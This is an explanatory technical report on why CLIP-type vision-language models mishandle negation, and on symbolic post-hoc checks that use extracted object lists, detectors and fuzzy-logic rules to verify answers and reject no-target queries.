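# Checking a vision model's outputs against objects and constraints that a language model extracts from text

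## The problem and the basic procedure

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that takes in both images and text. People use these models to search photo collections, caption pictures and answer questions about them. Many handle negation badly. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) gives the example "a kitchen with no toaster". A search for that phrase may well bring up kitchens with toasters.

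One remedy is a post-hoc check, which tests the output of a finished vision-language model without retraining it. A language model turns the sentence into a list of things that must be present in or absent from the image. A separate model searches the image for those things, and a fixed rule compares the result with the vision-language model's answer.

### How the word "toaster" raises the score

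The best-known image-search model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. A CLIP-type model has two halves. One turns an image $I$ into a vector $f(I)$, the other turns a text $t$ into a vector $g(t)$, and the score for the pair is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$s(I,t)=\frac{\langle f(I),\,g(t)\rangle}{\|f(I)\|\,\|g(t)\|}$$

A search ranks every image in the collection by this one number. Suppose the collection has two photographs of kitchens, one with a toaster and one without. The query names a kitchen and a toaster, so if the text vector mostly records which things are named, the photograph with the toaster ranks higher. The word "no" would have to move the vector a long way to reverse that, and in CLIP it hardly moves it. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) plots CLIP's vectors for captions of the form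 "X" and "not X", in 24 wordings each, and the two groups overlap.

*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti et al., 2026) shows the same failure with "a dog that is not on the grass" and traces it to CLIP's training, in which the model learns to tell matching image-caption pairs from mismatched ones within a batch. People rarely caption a photograph with what it lacks, and according to *Not Just What's There* (2026), no more than 0.7% of training captions contain negation. A batch also rarely contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass", so a model can reach a low training error while treating each caption as a bag of words.

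More data may not fully fix this. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, proved that a CLIP-type space cannot represent negation accurately, under some reasonable requirements for accuracy. The vector for "not chair" has to score lower with chairs than with anything else. It should also lie near "not penguin", since many pictures contain neither. But a vector that meets the first requirement ends up closer to "penguin" than to "not penguin". Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025), in *SpaceVLM*, also argue that a single vector cannot express a negation, however much training data is used.

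The negation can be detected inside the text half of the model. Sammani and colleagues had a language model negate 4,000 captions, and a linear classifier that read an intermediate layer distinguished the negated captions from the originals at least 99% of the time. The classifier might only be detecting words such as "not", which is far less than the model needs to do to rank the right kitchen first.

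### NegBench

Researchers usually measure this failure with NegBench, which Alhamoud and colleagues published with their analysis. It has about 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and chest X-rays. For each image, Alhamoud and colleagues note objects that are present and choose absent objects that commonly appear with them, so that every negation concerns something a viewer might have expected to see.

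The retrieval task adds a denial to an ordinary caption ("There is no x in the image"), and the model has to find the matching picture. In the other task, the model chooses which of four captions fits an image. The wrong captions affirm something absent or deny something present. Affirmative captions state only that something is present ("This image includes A"), negation-only captions state only that something is absent ("This image does not include B"), and hybrid captions do both ("This image includes A but not B"). A language model then rewords the captions to sound natural.

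CLIP answers a four-choice question by scoring the image against each caption and choosing the caption with the highest score. Pokhrel and colleagues ran the small ViT-B/32 version of OpenAI's CLIP on two sets of these questions. The 5,914 COCO questions use everyday photographs in which annotators have marked 80 kinds of object, while the 5,031 VOC2007 questions use a collection with only 20 kinds.

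| Right answer is | COCO accuracy | VOC2007 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 69.1% | 82.6% |
| Hybrid | 39.3% | 59.0% |
| Negation-only | 6.8% | 3.3% |
| All questions | 39.3% | 38.7% |

A model that ignored the image and guessed at random would score about 25%. A score of 6.8% is too low to come from guessing, so the model must be using information about the image in a way that favors wrong answers.

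In one of Pokhrel and colleagues' examples, the picture shows a tennis racket and no car. The right answer is "A car is not included in this image", but CLIP picks "No tennis racket is present in this image". The false denial scores higher because it mentions an object that is in the picture, which a correct negation-only caption never does. A correct hybrid caption mentions one object that is present, which is presumably why accuracy on those questions falls in between.

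Alhamoud and colleagues call this affirmation bias. The name can mislead, because the biased models pick negative sentences very often, since a denial scores much like an affirmation.

Because the error is so regular, the score still contains evidence about the racket. Anyone who knows that the caption describes a scene without a racket can correct the error by interpreting that evidence in reverse.

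CLIP fails less badly on the retrieval task. It ranks the right COCO photograph first for 30.4% of queries with the original captions and 25.0% with the negated ones. The negated query still contains the whole original caption, which largely determines the ranking. Sammani and colleagues also object that NegBench counts only one photograph as right for each query, although a query such as "The kitchen is clean and empty, with no person in sight" fits several.

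They had another model judge the results instead. CLIP's first-ranked photograph fitted the scene for 47.2% of queries, and for 40.3% it fitted the scene and also lacked the denied object. The denied object was therefore missing from about 85% of the photographs that fitted the scene. Much of that may be luck, since most photographs lack most objects, so the four-choice questions are better evidence of the failure. Retrieval gets much harder when the collection contains nearly identical images. Alhamoud and colleagues generated pairs of images that differ in a single object and tested NegCLIP, a CLIP variant trained for sensitivity to sentence structure, on them. With negated captions, the share of queries for which NegCLIP ranked the right image among the first five fell by 23 percentage points.

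Larger CLIP-type models did no better on the four-choice questions. Multimodal language models work differently. They convert the image into units that a language model can process alongside words, and then predict a text answer word by word. *Explicit Logic Channel for Validation and Enhancement of MLLMs on Zero-Shot Tasks* (Leong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open models of this type, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on the COCO questions. Accuracy ranged from 24% to 93%, so some of these models handle negation well while others do no better than guessing. Someone using a new model for a new task, with no labelled examples to test it on, does not know which kind they have.

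### Extract, look, compare

Leong and colleagues built their check for that situation, and it is a simple version of the basic procedure. For example, the text might be "a kitchen with a sink and an oven but no toaster".

The first step is extraction. They prompt a language model to sort the nouns of the sentence into those it states to be present and those it states to be absent. This present-or-absent label is the noun's polarity. For the kitchen, the output should be:

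```
{"present": ["kitchen", "sink", "oven"], "absent": ["toaster"]}
```

An open-vocabulary detector then searches the image. It draws boxes around whatever object a phrase names and gives each box a confidence score, whereas older detectors could detect only a fixed set of categories. Leong and colleagues use a detector named Grounding DINO. It receives the word "toaster" but never the word "no", so it doesn't have to understand negation, which CLIP-type models handle poorly.

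The last step is a fixed rule. Suppose the best boxes for kitchen, sink and oven score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the best box for a toaster scores 0.6. (These numbers are invented.) Everything on the "present" list has to be there, so the rule takes the lowest score on it, 0.7. A single item from the "absent" list is enough to make the sentence false, so there the rule takes the highest score, 0.6. It then combines the two:

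$$\sqrt{0.7\times(1-0.6)}\approx 0.53$$

If the best toaster box had scored only 0.1, the result would have been 0.79. On a four-choice question, the rule calculates this result for each caption and selects the caption with the highest. If that caption differs from the model's choice, at least one of the two is wrong, and a person can look into it.

Only the list and the rule are symbolic. Anyone can read them, and the same list with the same scores always gives the same verdict. The extractor and the detector are neural networks, and the rule passes on their mistakes. If the language model lists the toaster as "present", the rule will favour kitchens with toasters. If the detector misses a toaster half hidden behind a bread bin, the rule will treat the kitchen as having no toaster. A person can inspect the result to see which of these mistakes occurred, which a bare similarity score does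 not allow.

The two-list format also can't represent a negated relation between objects. In "a dog that is not on the grass", the grass may well be in the picture, with the dog on a path beside it, but it doesn't have to be, so putting "grass" on either list misstates the phrase.

### Earlier work

Researchers were turning captions into lists of facts before CLIP. Schuster, Krishna and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Semantically Precise Scene Graphs from Textual Descriptions for Improved Image Retrieval*, wrote nine grammatical patterns that extract objects, attributes and relations from a sentence. From "A man is looking at his black watch" they obtain a man, a watch, the attribute "black" and two relations, that the man looks at the watch and that he has it. Their list of constructions does not include negation. Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *SPICE*, adapted that parser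 to grade machine-written captions. *SPICE* splits "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" into six propositions, such as that there is a girl and that she is young, and matches them against the propositions in human-written captions of the same image. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, looked up a caption's words in a synonym list for the 80 COCO categories and compared the result with the objects that annotators had marked or mentioned. Between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions, depending on the captioning model, contained an object hallucination, meaning an object that the caption asserts but the image lacks. Their word matching ignores negation, so a caption that correctly reported "no toaster" would be counted as containing a hallucinated toaster. Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *FACTUAL*, found that existing parsers often lost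 a caption's meaning or represented the same meaning in different ways. Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ALOHa*, point out that the adjective "orange" can be parsed as a fruit, and that nouns like "background" can be extracted although they name no object one could find in a picture. They used a language model as the parser instead, which could also mark an object as uncertain when the caption said "possibly a Frisbee". With GPT-3.5, the parsing error rate on their test captions was about 3%.

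### Where approaches differ

Researchers have since varied the procedure. Leong and colleagues run it alongside the model to produce a separate judgment based on detected objects. A more cautious design also checks the intermediate steps and allows the answer that nothing in the image fits the description. Another splits a long caption or an image-generation prompt into single claims and checks each one. Pokhrel and colleagues extract the negation and use it to correct CLIP's score. Other approaches do without a check. Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tune CLIP on millions of captions that contain negation, and a user with a capable multimodal language model can ask it whether the image contains a toaster.

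The choice among these depends on how often a language model gets the objects and their polarity right, and on how strongly a detector's failure to find a toaster suggests that there isn't one. It also depends on whether agreement between a model and its check is a sign that both are correct, since the two may have learned from the same pictures and make the same mistakes. A check adds at least two more models to every query, and that time and computing power might be better used to run a stronger vision-language model.

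## Position one: a separate check that decides from detected objects

Leong and colleagues found that a multimodal language model's performance on other tasks is a poor guide to its performance on a new one. Gemma-3-12B, one of the eleven models they tested, answered 72% of the COCO negation questions correctly but succeeded only 9% of the time at finding a person from a short description. Newer versions are not reliably better. InternVL 3.5 scored 84% on the COCO questions, while its predecessor, InternVL 3.0, scored 93%.

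Proponents of this position treat the vision model as a black box. It takes an image and a text and returns the most probable answer, but the user cannot see what led to that answer. Asking the model to explain itself is of limited help because the same network produces both the answer and the explanation. Other researchers have trained models to mark the part of the image that supports an answer, but this requires new datasets in which people have marked those parts.

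Leong and colleagues run a second procedure beside the model, and neither has access to the other's answer. They call the model the Implicit Logic Channel and the check the Explicit Logic Channel. The check uses only things a person can inspect, which are a list of nouns, boxes drawn on the image and a short calculation. In one of their examples, both the model and the benchmark's official answer miss a bus that is partly hidden at the left of the photograph. The detector draws a box around the bus, so anyone can see that the check is right.

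The European Conference on Computer Vision accepted the paper for its September 2026 meeting, according to *2 Papers Accepted at ECCV 2026*, a notice from A*STAR, the Singapore research agency where the work was done. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (Gu, Leong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, proposes a related measure of logical consistency that also needs no labels.

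### How a noun gets its score

In *Grounding DINO* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), the detector converts the image into more than 10,000 vectors, each representing a small part of the picture, and selects the 900 that best match the words it has received. It refines each of these into a box. To label a box, it takes the dot product of the box's vector and each word's vector. A high score means that the region looks like what the word names. By default, the detector then discards every box whose highest score is below a threshold (Hugging Face documentation).

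This is close to what CLIP does, except that the detector compares single regions with single nouns instead of the whole image with the whole sentence. Liu and colleagues also prevent unrelated nouns in the same query from influencing each other's vectors, so adding "bench" does not change the vector for "dog".

The detector may draw several boxes for one noun. In a photograph of four dogs, it should draw four boxes for "dog", and the check uses the highest of their scores. That is reasonable for checking that there is a dog, because one is enough. But the check doesn't verify the number of objects, so a caption that mentions two dogs gets the same score whether the photograph shows two dogs or one.

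### The rule for combining scores

Write $P(O)$ for the score of an object's best box. The check first reduces each of the two lists to one number:

$$P(\text{pos})=\min_{O\ \text{listed present}}P(O),\qquad P(\text{neg})=\max_{O\ \text{listed absent}}P(O)$$

The caption's score is then

$$S=\begin{cases}P(\text{pos}) & \text{if it only states presences}\\[2pt] 1-P(\text{neg}) & \text{if it only states absences}\\[2pt] \sqrt{P(\text{pos})\,\bigl(1-P(\text{neg})\bigr)} & \text{if it does both}\end{cases}$$

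As in the kitchen example, the minimum stands for "all of these are there" and the maximum for "none of these is there". The second can also be written as a minimum, $1-\max(b,c)=\min(1-b,\,1-c)$, because none of the objects is there when all of them are missing.

These formulas come from fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*, the minimum is the most popular rule of its kind for "and", and $1-x$ is the best-known rule for "not".

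Leong and colleagues call the results probabilities, but taking the minimum can overstate the probability that all the objects are present. Suppose the true probabilities that three objects are in the picture are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the objects occur independently, the probability that all three are there is the product, about 0.50. The minimum is 0.7, which is the highest the probability of all three could be. It is correct only if the least certain object never appears without the other two.

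The minimum is more practical anyway, because the four captions of a question may name different numbers of objects, and a product gets smaller with every object added. Five objects that each score 0.9 have a minimum of 0.9 but a product of 0.59, so multiplying the scores could make a long, accurate caption lose to a short, doubtful one.

The square root is there for the same reason. If the present objects and the absences both score 0.8, their plain product is 0.64, which would put captions that make both kinds of claim at a disadvantage. The square root brings the result back to 0.8. It also lets a strong half of the caption make up for a weak one, so a half-true caption can still score fairly well. With 0.9 for the presences and 0.4 for the absences, the caption gets 0.6, whereas taking the minimum would give 0.4.

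### A worked question

This example uses invented scores for a NegBench-style question about a photograph of a dog leaping for a frisbee in a park with no bench. The detector draws two boxes for "dog", with scores of 0.80 and 0.35. The frisbee is small and blurred, and its best box scores 0.45. A fallen log looks somewhat like a bench and scores 0.30 for "bench".

| Caption | Calculation | Score |
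|---|---|---|
| A. This image includes a dog and a bench. | min(0.80, 0.30) | 0.30 |
| B. This image does not include a frisbee. | 1 − 0.45 | 0.55 |
| C. This image includes a dog but not a bench. | √(0.80 × 0.70) | 0.75 |
| D. This image includes a bench but not a frisbee. | √(0.30 × 0.55) | 0.41 |

The check correctly chooses C. If the model being tested chose B, a person could tell within a few seconds which answer is right by looking at the box around the frisbee in the photograph.

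The result depends on objects that the right caption doesn't mention. If the frisbee were blurrier and scored 0.20, caption B would rise to 0.80 and win, even though the dog and the bench hadn't changed. If no box for the frisbee passed the detector's threshold, its score would presumably be zero, and the check would treat the false claim that there is no frisbee as certain.

This affects affirmative captions more than the others. If caption C were instead "This image includes a dog and a frisbee", which is also true, it would score only 0.45, the lower of the two objects' scores, and the check would wrongly choose B. In general, a caption that affirms a single object beats one that denies the same object only if the object scores above 0.5. The check therefore has an implicit threshold of 0.5, whether or not the detector's scores for real objects usually reach it.

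CLIP tends to give the same kind of wrong answer, as it did with the tennis racket, but for a different reason. The check outputs "no frisbee" when the detector has trouble finding the frisbee, so a plainly visible frisbee should cause an error in CLIP but not in the check.

### Finding a person from a short description

The second version handles referring expressions, which are phrases that pick out one thing in an image. Here, that thing is always a person, and the answer is a box around that person. Leong and colleagues use the HC-RefCOCOg collection, whose expressions average about nine words.

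Given the phrase "the man in the orange shirt with a guitar", the language model should extract "orange shirt" and "guitar", the objects that go with the person, including their colours. The detector draws boxes around every person in the photograph and every object that matches "orange shirt" or "guitar". Each person's score then combines two kinds of evidence.

The first is a match score. The check cuts each person out of the photograph and gives the cut-out and the whole expression to a vision-language model, which rates how well they match. For this collection, the check uses EvaCLIP-8B, a large CLIP-type model.

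The second is how far the objects lie within the person's box. For an object box $o$ and a person box $h$, the check calculates

$$R(o,h)=\frac{\text{area shared by } o \text{ and } h}{\text{area of } o}$$

Dividing by the object's own area makes sense because a shirt covers only part of its wearer. A shirt that lies wholly inside a man's box gets 1, however small it is. If there are several orange shirts, the check uses the one with the highest value for that man. With $K$ objects, the person's final score is the average of the $K+1$ numbers:

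$$P(h)=\frac{1}{K+1}\left(\text{match}(h)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_{l}R(o_{kl},h)\right)$$

Here $o_{kl}$ is the $l$-th box that the detector found for object $k$. Suppose the photograph shows two men, again with invented numbers. The first has a match score of 0.6, and his box contains all of the orange shirt and 70% of the guitar, so his average is 0.77. The second has a match score of 0.5, and his box contains none of the orange shirt but 40% of the guitar, because he is standing close by. His average is 0.30, so the check chooses the first man.

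An average is less affected by a missed object than the minimum used in the multiple-choice version. If the detector misses the guitar altogether, both men's scores lose the same term, and the shirt can still distinguish them. With the minimum, one missed object would reduce every candidate's score to zero.

The overlap is a crude proxy for the relation the words describe. A man holding a guitar and a man standing behind one can have identical overlaps. An object that belongs to a person but lies outside the person's box, such as a dog on a long lead, adds nothing. The formula also doesn't use the detector's confidence in the object, so a doubtful guitar box counts as much as an obvious one.

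For a report on negation, the more serious limitation is that this version has no list of absent things, so it lacks the logic that made the multiple-choice version robust to negation. Given "the man without a hat", the language model would probably return "hat", because its instructions ask only for the objects. The overlap would then count in favour of a man who is wearing one. EvaCLIP may well make the same mistake, since it is a CLIP-type model.

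### Finding a person from a paragraph

The third version is for HC-RefLoCo, a collection whose descriptions average 93 words. Most of those words do little to identify anyone. In an example from Leong and colleagues, the first sentence introduces a park on a Sunday, and the second mentions people doing various activities. Only the third describes the woman to be identified, who is wearing red sportswear and sitting on a bench. The fourth mentions a blue bottle beside her.

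The language model sorts the sentences into three categories. Essential facts describe the person, including clothes, posture and actions. Non-essential facts are mostly about objects, such as the bottle. The third category is the environment, which also covers other people in the scene. The detector finds all the people, and a vision-language model rates every cut-out person against every sentence. The person's score is a weighted sum:

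$$P(h)=\sum_{k}u(S_k)\,\text{match}(h,S_k)$$

The weight $u(S_k)$ is high for essential facts, moderate for non-essential ones and very low for the environment. The second sentence describes the park and would fit almost anyone there, so its low weight keeps it from outweighing the red sportswear.

In this version the detector looks only for people, not for the bottle, and the calculation does not use overlaps between boxes. Only the division into sentences, their categories and the weighted sum remain from the explicit procedure.

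Cutting people out of the photograph also removes information about where they are. One description in the collection is of a soldier "in the middle of a group of three", but the cut-out shows only him, not his position in the group. The check ranked him second, while the multimodal language model, which had the whole photograph, chose correctly. The sorting instructions can make this worse because they give "She is standing in line with other firefighters" as an example of an environment sentence. A sentence about a person's position in a group may therefore get almost no weight, even when it is the best clue.

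The check did better on another photograph of soldiers. The description mentioned a uniform, a helmet and a vest, which matched several of the men, and also gave the name on one man's chest. Given the full description, the model chose the wrong soldier. The check rated each sentence separately and chose the right man.

### Accuracy without the model's help

Leong and colleagues also measured how often the check is right when it answers alone. For the person-finding tasks, an answer counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted box and the annotators' box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

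| Task | Check alone | Best of the 11 models | Models ahead of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegBench, COCO | 75.8% | 93.2% | 5 |
| NegBench, VOC2007 | 86.8% | 95.4% | 5 |
| HC-RefCOCOg, test set | 80.1% | 81.8% | 2 |
| HC-RefLoCo, test set | 81.5% | 94.2% | 3 |

The check is much more accurate than the small CLIP model that Pokhrel and colleagues tested, which scored about 39% on both sets of NegBench questions. It is clearly less accurate than the best multimodal language models. Someone who already knew that InternVL 3.0 was the right choice for these questions would lose accuracy by replacing it with the check. Leong and colleagues instead use the check to estimate which model is good, and to improve a model's answers by adding the check's scores to the model's.

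The COCO result is less impressive than it looks, because NegBench suits this check unusually well. Its captions only list which objects are present and which are absent, so two lists of nouns can capture their meaning. None includes a phrase like "a dog that is not on the grass", which the lists would misrepresent. The check still gets about a quarter of the questions wrong. Some of these will be faults in the official answers, as with the half-hidden bus. Replacing Mistral with Qwen3 as the extractor raised accuracy only from 75.8% to 76.1%, so the choice of language model explains little of the error.

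On the person-finding tasks, the check is best at drawing exact boxes. It beats all eleven models on both test sets when the predicted and correct boxes must share at least 90% of their combined area, though by less than two percentage points. This is presumably because its boxes come from a model trained to draw them, while a multimodal language model has to write the coordinates as text.

The choice of matching model matters much more than the choice of extractor in these tasks. On the HC-RefCOCOg validation set, the check scored 80.7% with EvaCLIP and 69.5% with InternVL 2.0, a multimodal language model. On the long descriptions of HC-RefLoCo, the check did better with InternVL 2.0, scoring 80.4% compared with 68.1% for EvaCLIP. Someone with a new task and no labelled examples would not know which model to use, and the wrong choice could lower the score by 11 or 12 points.

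It also limits how much of the decision a person can inspect. In the multiple-choice version, each caption's score follows from boxes that anyone can look at, but the person-finding versions add a match score that can't be checked this way. With InternVL 2.0, this score is a number between 0 and 1 that the model gives for how similar the description and the cut-out are. InternVL 2.0 is also one of the eleven models under test, so on the long descriptions its outputs are checked partly with its own similarity scores.

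## Position two: checking each step and allowing the answer "nothing there"

Leong and colleagues' person-finding check scores everyone in the photograph and chooses the person with the highest score, however low that score is. Given "the man in the orange shirt with a guitar" and a photograph of two men in suits, it will choose one of them. This doesn't matter on the collections they used, where the person described is always in the picture. But a robot looking for a particular cup will pass through many rooms without it, and the correct output there is no box.

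Researchers call this a no-target case. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue in *VIRO* that multi-step systems handle such cases badly because they have no proper way to answer "nothing there" and they treat each step's output as correct, so a false detection at the start carries through every later step.

### Programs that always return a box

The systems they criticise go back to VisProg, which Gupta and Kembhavi introduced in *Visual Programming* (2022). VisProg gives the language model GPT-3 a few example instructions, each with a short program, and GPT-3 then writes a program for a new instruction. For "Replace the red car with a blue car", the program divides the image into objects, selects the one that best matches "red car", and has an image generator paint a blue car in its place. A user can look at the output of each step to see where something went wrong.

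The selection step scores every region against "red car" with CLIP and takes the highest, so it always selects a region, even if the photograph contains no car. If there is a red postbox, the step may well select that, and the edit will turn it into a blue car. Gupta and Kembhavi found that this step was a major source of errors in image editing.

In *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023), the language model writes ordinary Python instead. ViperGPT's `find` function can return an empty list, so a program could report that nothing matches. However, the language model imitates the example programs in its instructions, and several of these avoid that outcome. The example for "black cup on top of the table" treats the whole image as the table if it finds no table, and returns the first cup it found if no cup is on the table. The example for "the man with the hat" returns the man who best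 matches "hat", even if none of the men is wearing one. If there is no man, it returns the whole image.

These defaults keep the program from crashing. They also suited the test, because RefCOCO, the standard collection of referring expressions, only has expressions that describe something in the photograph, so guessing scores better than giving an empty answer. ViperGPT found 72.0% of the targets, more than the other systems in the comparison that had no training on the task. Yang, Ling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* that ordinary training also encourages multimodal language models to guess, because a random box may happen to overlap the target while "None" always counts as an error.

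### One check at the end

*NAVER* (Cai, Ke and colleagues, 2025) added a final check. A detector finds the relevant objects, a language model turns the description into logical rules, and a solver ranks the candidates by how likely they are to satisfy the rules. A multimodal language model then checks whether the top candidate fits the description. If it doesn't, NAVER tries the next candidate, and returns to the detection step when none are left.

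Park and colleagues think that this check comes too late. Suppose the expression is "an elephant to the left of a man", but the photograph shows a grey boulder to the left of a man. The detector looks for an elephant and draws a box around the boulder. The next step only compares positions, so it accepts the box. The mistake can then be caught only by checking the final answer.

NAVER can continue searching even after its final check correctly answers "no". When its detection step finds nothing, it searches again with a lower threshold and accepts boxes it had discarded as too doubtful. After a fixed number of retries, it returns a target based on whatever information it has. The late check and the strong bias towards returning a box are separate weaknesses, and Park and colleagues' results suggest that the second matters more.

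### VIRO's programs

VIRO also has a language model write a program, but the program can only use eleven fixed operators. FIND detects objects by name. PROPERTY filters them by colour, clothing or activity, and four others select objects by their position, rank, size or distance from the camera. FIND_DIRECTION, FIND_NEAR, FIND_INSIDE and RELATIVE_DEPTH compare one set of objects with another, and RESULT ends the program. For the elephant, the program would look like this:

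```
A = FIND(object_name='elephant')
B = FIND(object_name='man')
C = FIND_DIRECTION(object=A, reference_object=B, direction='left')
FINAL_RESULT = RESULT(object=C)
```

A validator sends malformed programs back to the language model before anything runs. Each operator then returns the boxes that pass its test. If no box passes, the operator returns an empty set, the program stops, and the answer is that the image contains no target. In ViperGPT, a program checks for an empty result only if the language model writes that check.

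### The test inside FIND

FIND first asks Grounding DINO for boxes that match the name. It then cuts each box out of the image and has a CLIP model compare the crop with the name and with a bank of $K$ common categories. For a crop $I_j$ and a name $l$, the score is

$$S(l\mid I_j)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(I_j,l)/\tau}}{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(I_j,l)/\tau}+e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(I_j,c_k)/\tau}}$$

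Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is CLIP's cosine similarity, $c_k$ is a category from the bank, and $\tau$ is a small number that magnifies differences between similarities. Each term is the probability that the crop shows an elephant rather than, say, a car, if those were the only two possibilities. The score is the average of these probabilities, and FIND keeps the box if the score reaches a threshold.

In an invented example, the bank is "person", "car" and "chair", and $\tau=0.01$. The boulder's similarity to "elephant" is 0.22, and its similarities to the three categories are 0.20, 0.21 and 0.23. The comparisons give 0.88, 0.73 and 0.27, so the score is 0.63. A real elephant might have a similarity of 0.28 to "elephant" and about 0.20 to the others, and so score nearly 1. With a threshold of 0.8, FIND would reject the boulder and return an empty set. The program would then stop at its first line,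 without looking for the man.

The result depends on what the bank contains. The boulder fails here partly because it looks slightly more like a chair than an elephant. If the bank contained only "person" and "car", the boulder would score 0.81 and pass. Passing means that the crop looks more like an elephant than like the common objects in the bank, which may not include the object that the detector misidentified.

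Park and colleagues also adjust the threshold for each name, because CLIP tends to give higher scores to labels that were common in its training data, such as "person". They took five images from each class of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, cropped out the objects, and scored all 5,000 crops against the name. They set the threshold at the score that the top 10% of crops reach. Very few of those crops show elephants, so a box passes as an elephant if it scores higher for that name than about nine in ten assorted objects, which a grey boulder might do.

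### Relations, attributes and negation

Some no-target cases contain all the right objects in the wrong arrangement. If the expression is "a man to the left of an elephant" and the man is standing on the right, both FIND steps succeed. FIND_DIRECTION then keeps only men who are to the left of at least one elephant. No man passes this test, so the program stops. RELATIVE_DEPTH does the same for "in front of" and "behind", using a model that estimates distance from the camera. FIND_INSIDE rejects an object whose box does not overlap the reference object's box.

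PROPERTY is less suited to rejecting every candidate. It converts CLIP's scores for the candidates into shares that add up to 1, and combines each share with a score from Grounding DINO. If the photograph contains one man, his share is 1 whether his shirt is red or blue, so only the Grounding DINO score can lower his combined score.

VIRO has no operator for "not". The language model would presumably pass a phrase like "without a hat" to PROPERTY, where CLIP's bias would apply again. So VIRO can report that an elephant is missing, but descriptions that contain a negation are still a problem. FIND could help with the kitchen that has no toaster, since an empty result for "toaster" is the evidence needed. But the program would have to count that result as a success, and VIRO's programs stop when FIND returns nothing.

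### Results on people who are not there

Park and colleagues tested VIRO on two datasets. They used RefCOCO to measure how many targets it finds, with the same overlap requirement as in Leong and colleagues' person-finding tests. For cases with no target, they used gRefCOCO, an extension of RefCOCO. According to *GREx* (2026), 34,537 of gRefCOCO's 259,859 expressions describe nothing in the image.

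These expressions are harder than random mismatches. Without restrictions, annotators tended to write simple, general phrases that stood out from the others, so *GRES* (2023) introduced two rules. The expression can't be totally irrelevant to the image, and an annotator who struggles to invent one may borrow a deceptive expression from another image.

The table shows the results on the testA sets, where RefCOCO's targets are people. Balanced accuracy is the average of the other two columns.

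| System | No-target cases rejected | Targets found | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViperGPT | 0.2% | 66.7% | 33.4% |
| NAVER | 3.4% | 64.2% | 33.8% |
| Grounding DINO alone | 22.8% | 57.2% | 40.0% |
| VIRO | 50.2% | 71.9% | 61.1% |
| NAVER without retries | 71.6% | 54.8% | 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, told it may return an empty list | 47.3% | 91.7% | 69.5% |

ViperGPT and NAVER score below the 50% balanced accuracy that a system would get by answering "nothing there" every time, without using the image. ViperGPT's score is partly due to how Park and colleagues counted rejections. They accepted only an empty result, but ViperGPT's programs often return the whole image when they find nothing. This rule is fair for someone who needs a usable answer, but it means that 0.2% understates how often ViperGPT fails to detect the object.

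Grounding DINO can also reject an expression, by returning no box when no score reaches its threshold. This is the simplest solution, but it doesn't work very well. *GREC* (2023) applied a score threshold to older models that found about 85% of RefCOCO's targets, and their results dropped noticeably on gRefCOCO.

VIRO rejects far more no-target cases than the earlier program-based systems and also finds more targets. Its ability to reject slightly lowers the share of targets it finds. It found 71.9% of them, compared with 75.0% when Park and colleagues forced it to return a box every time.

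The result that fits Park and colleagues' argument least well is NAVER's performance without retries. When they made NAVER stop as soon as any stage found no target, its balanced accuracy rose from 33.8% to 63.2%, slightly above VIRO's. So NAVER could already detect most no-target cases, but its retries were overriding the result. In VIRO's own ablation, most of the gain over the plain detector also comes from the operators, before Park and colleagues add the special tests.

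The same experiment provides some support for early checks. Of the modified NAVER's correct rejections, 67.8% came from the detection stage, 11.7% from the logic stage and 20.5% from the final question. The final question might also have caught many of the cases rejected earlier, but they didn't need to get that far. The modified NAVER also misses more real targets than VIRO does, so VIRO is the better choice if most images contain the target.

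### One sentence added to a prompt

Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a multimodal language model from Alibaba, has the highest balanced accuracy in the table, and it does not explicitly check each step. Park and colleagues asked it to detect the described object and return a list of boxes, and added, "If there is no object, return []."

Without that line, it rejected 3.1% of the no-target cases and found 94.7% of the targets, a balanced accuracy of 48.9%. Adding the line raised the rejection rate by 44 percentage points and lowered the share of targets found by three. Much of the apparent inability to recognise an absent person therefore came from how the prompt asked for the answer, as with NAVER's retries.

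Park and colleagues class Qwen as fully supervised, their term for models that learned from RefCOCO's own annotations, and do not count it as a direct competitor. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026) report in *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?* that Qwen's developers have not disclosed what data they used to teach it to locate objects. Qwen's advantage in finding people may have more to do with training data than with the lack of explicit steps. VIRO uses a small version of Grounding DINO that was not trained on RefCOCO. NAVER's official configuration uses a larger version fine-tuned on RefCOCO, and it found 91.7% of the same targets, which matches Qwen's figure.

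The objection matters less for the no-target cases, because neither Qwen nor VIRO was fine-tuned on gRefCOCO. VIRO is slightly ahead on these cases, with 50.2% against Qwen's 47.3%. The gap is wider on testB, where the targets are objects instead of people (52.9% against 45.1%).

Which system is better in practice depends on how often the target is missing. If a share $p$ of the images has no target, VIRO gives more right answers than Qwen when

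$$0.502\,p+0.719\,(1-p)>0.473\,p+0.917\,(1-p)$$

This requires $p$ to be above about 87%. It could easily be that high for someone searching a large photo collection for one particular person, but neither system would be much help. If 10 of 1,000 photographs showed the person, VIRO would find about 7 of them and draw about 490 false boxes, while Qwen would find about 9 and draw about 520. Real collections should be easier, because most of their photographs don't resemble the description as closely as gRefCOCO's no-target cases do.

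### Video in which the object comes and goes

VIRO writes its program from the text alone, so it can run the same program on every image. This suits RefEgo, a collection of first-person videos in which the described object is visible in some frames and missing from others. A frame counts as correct if the system returns the right box, or returns no box when the object is missing.

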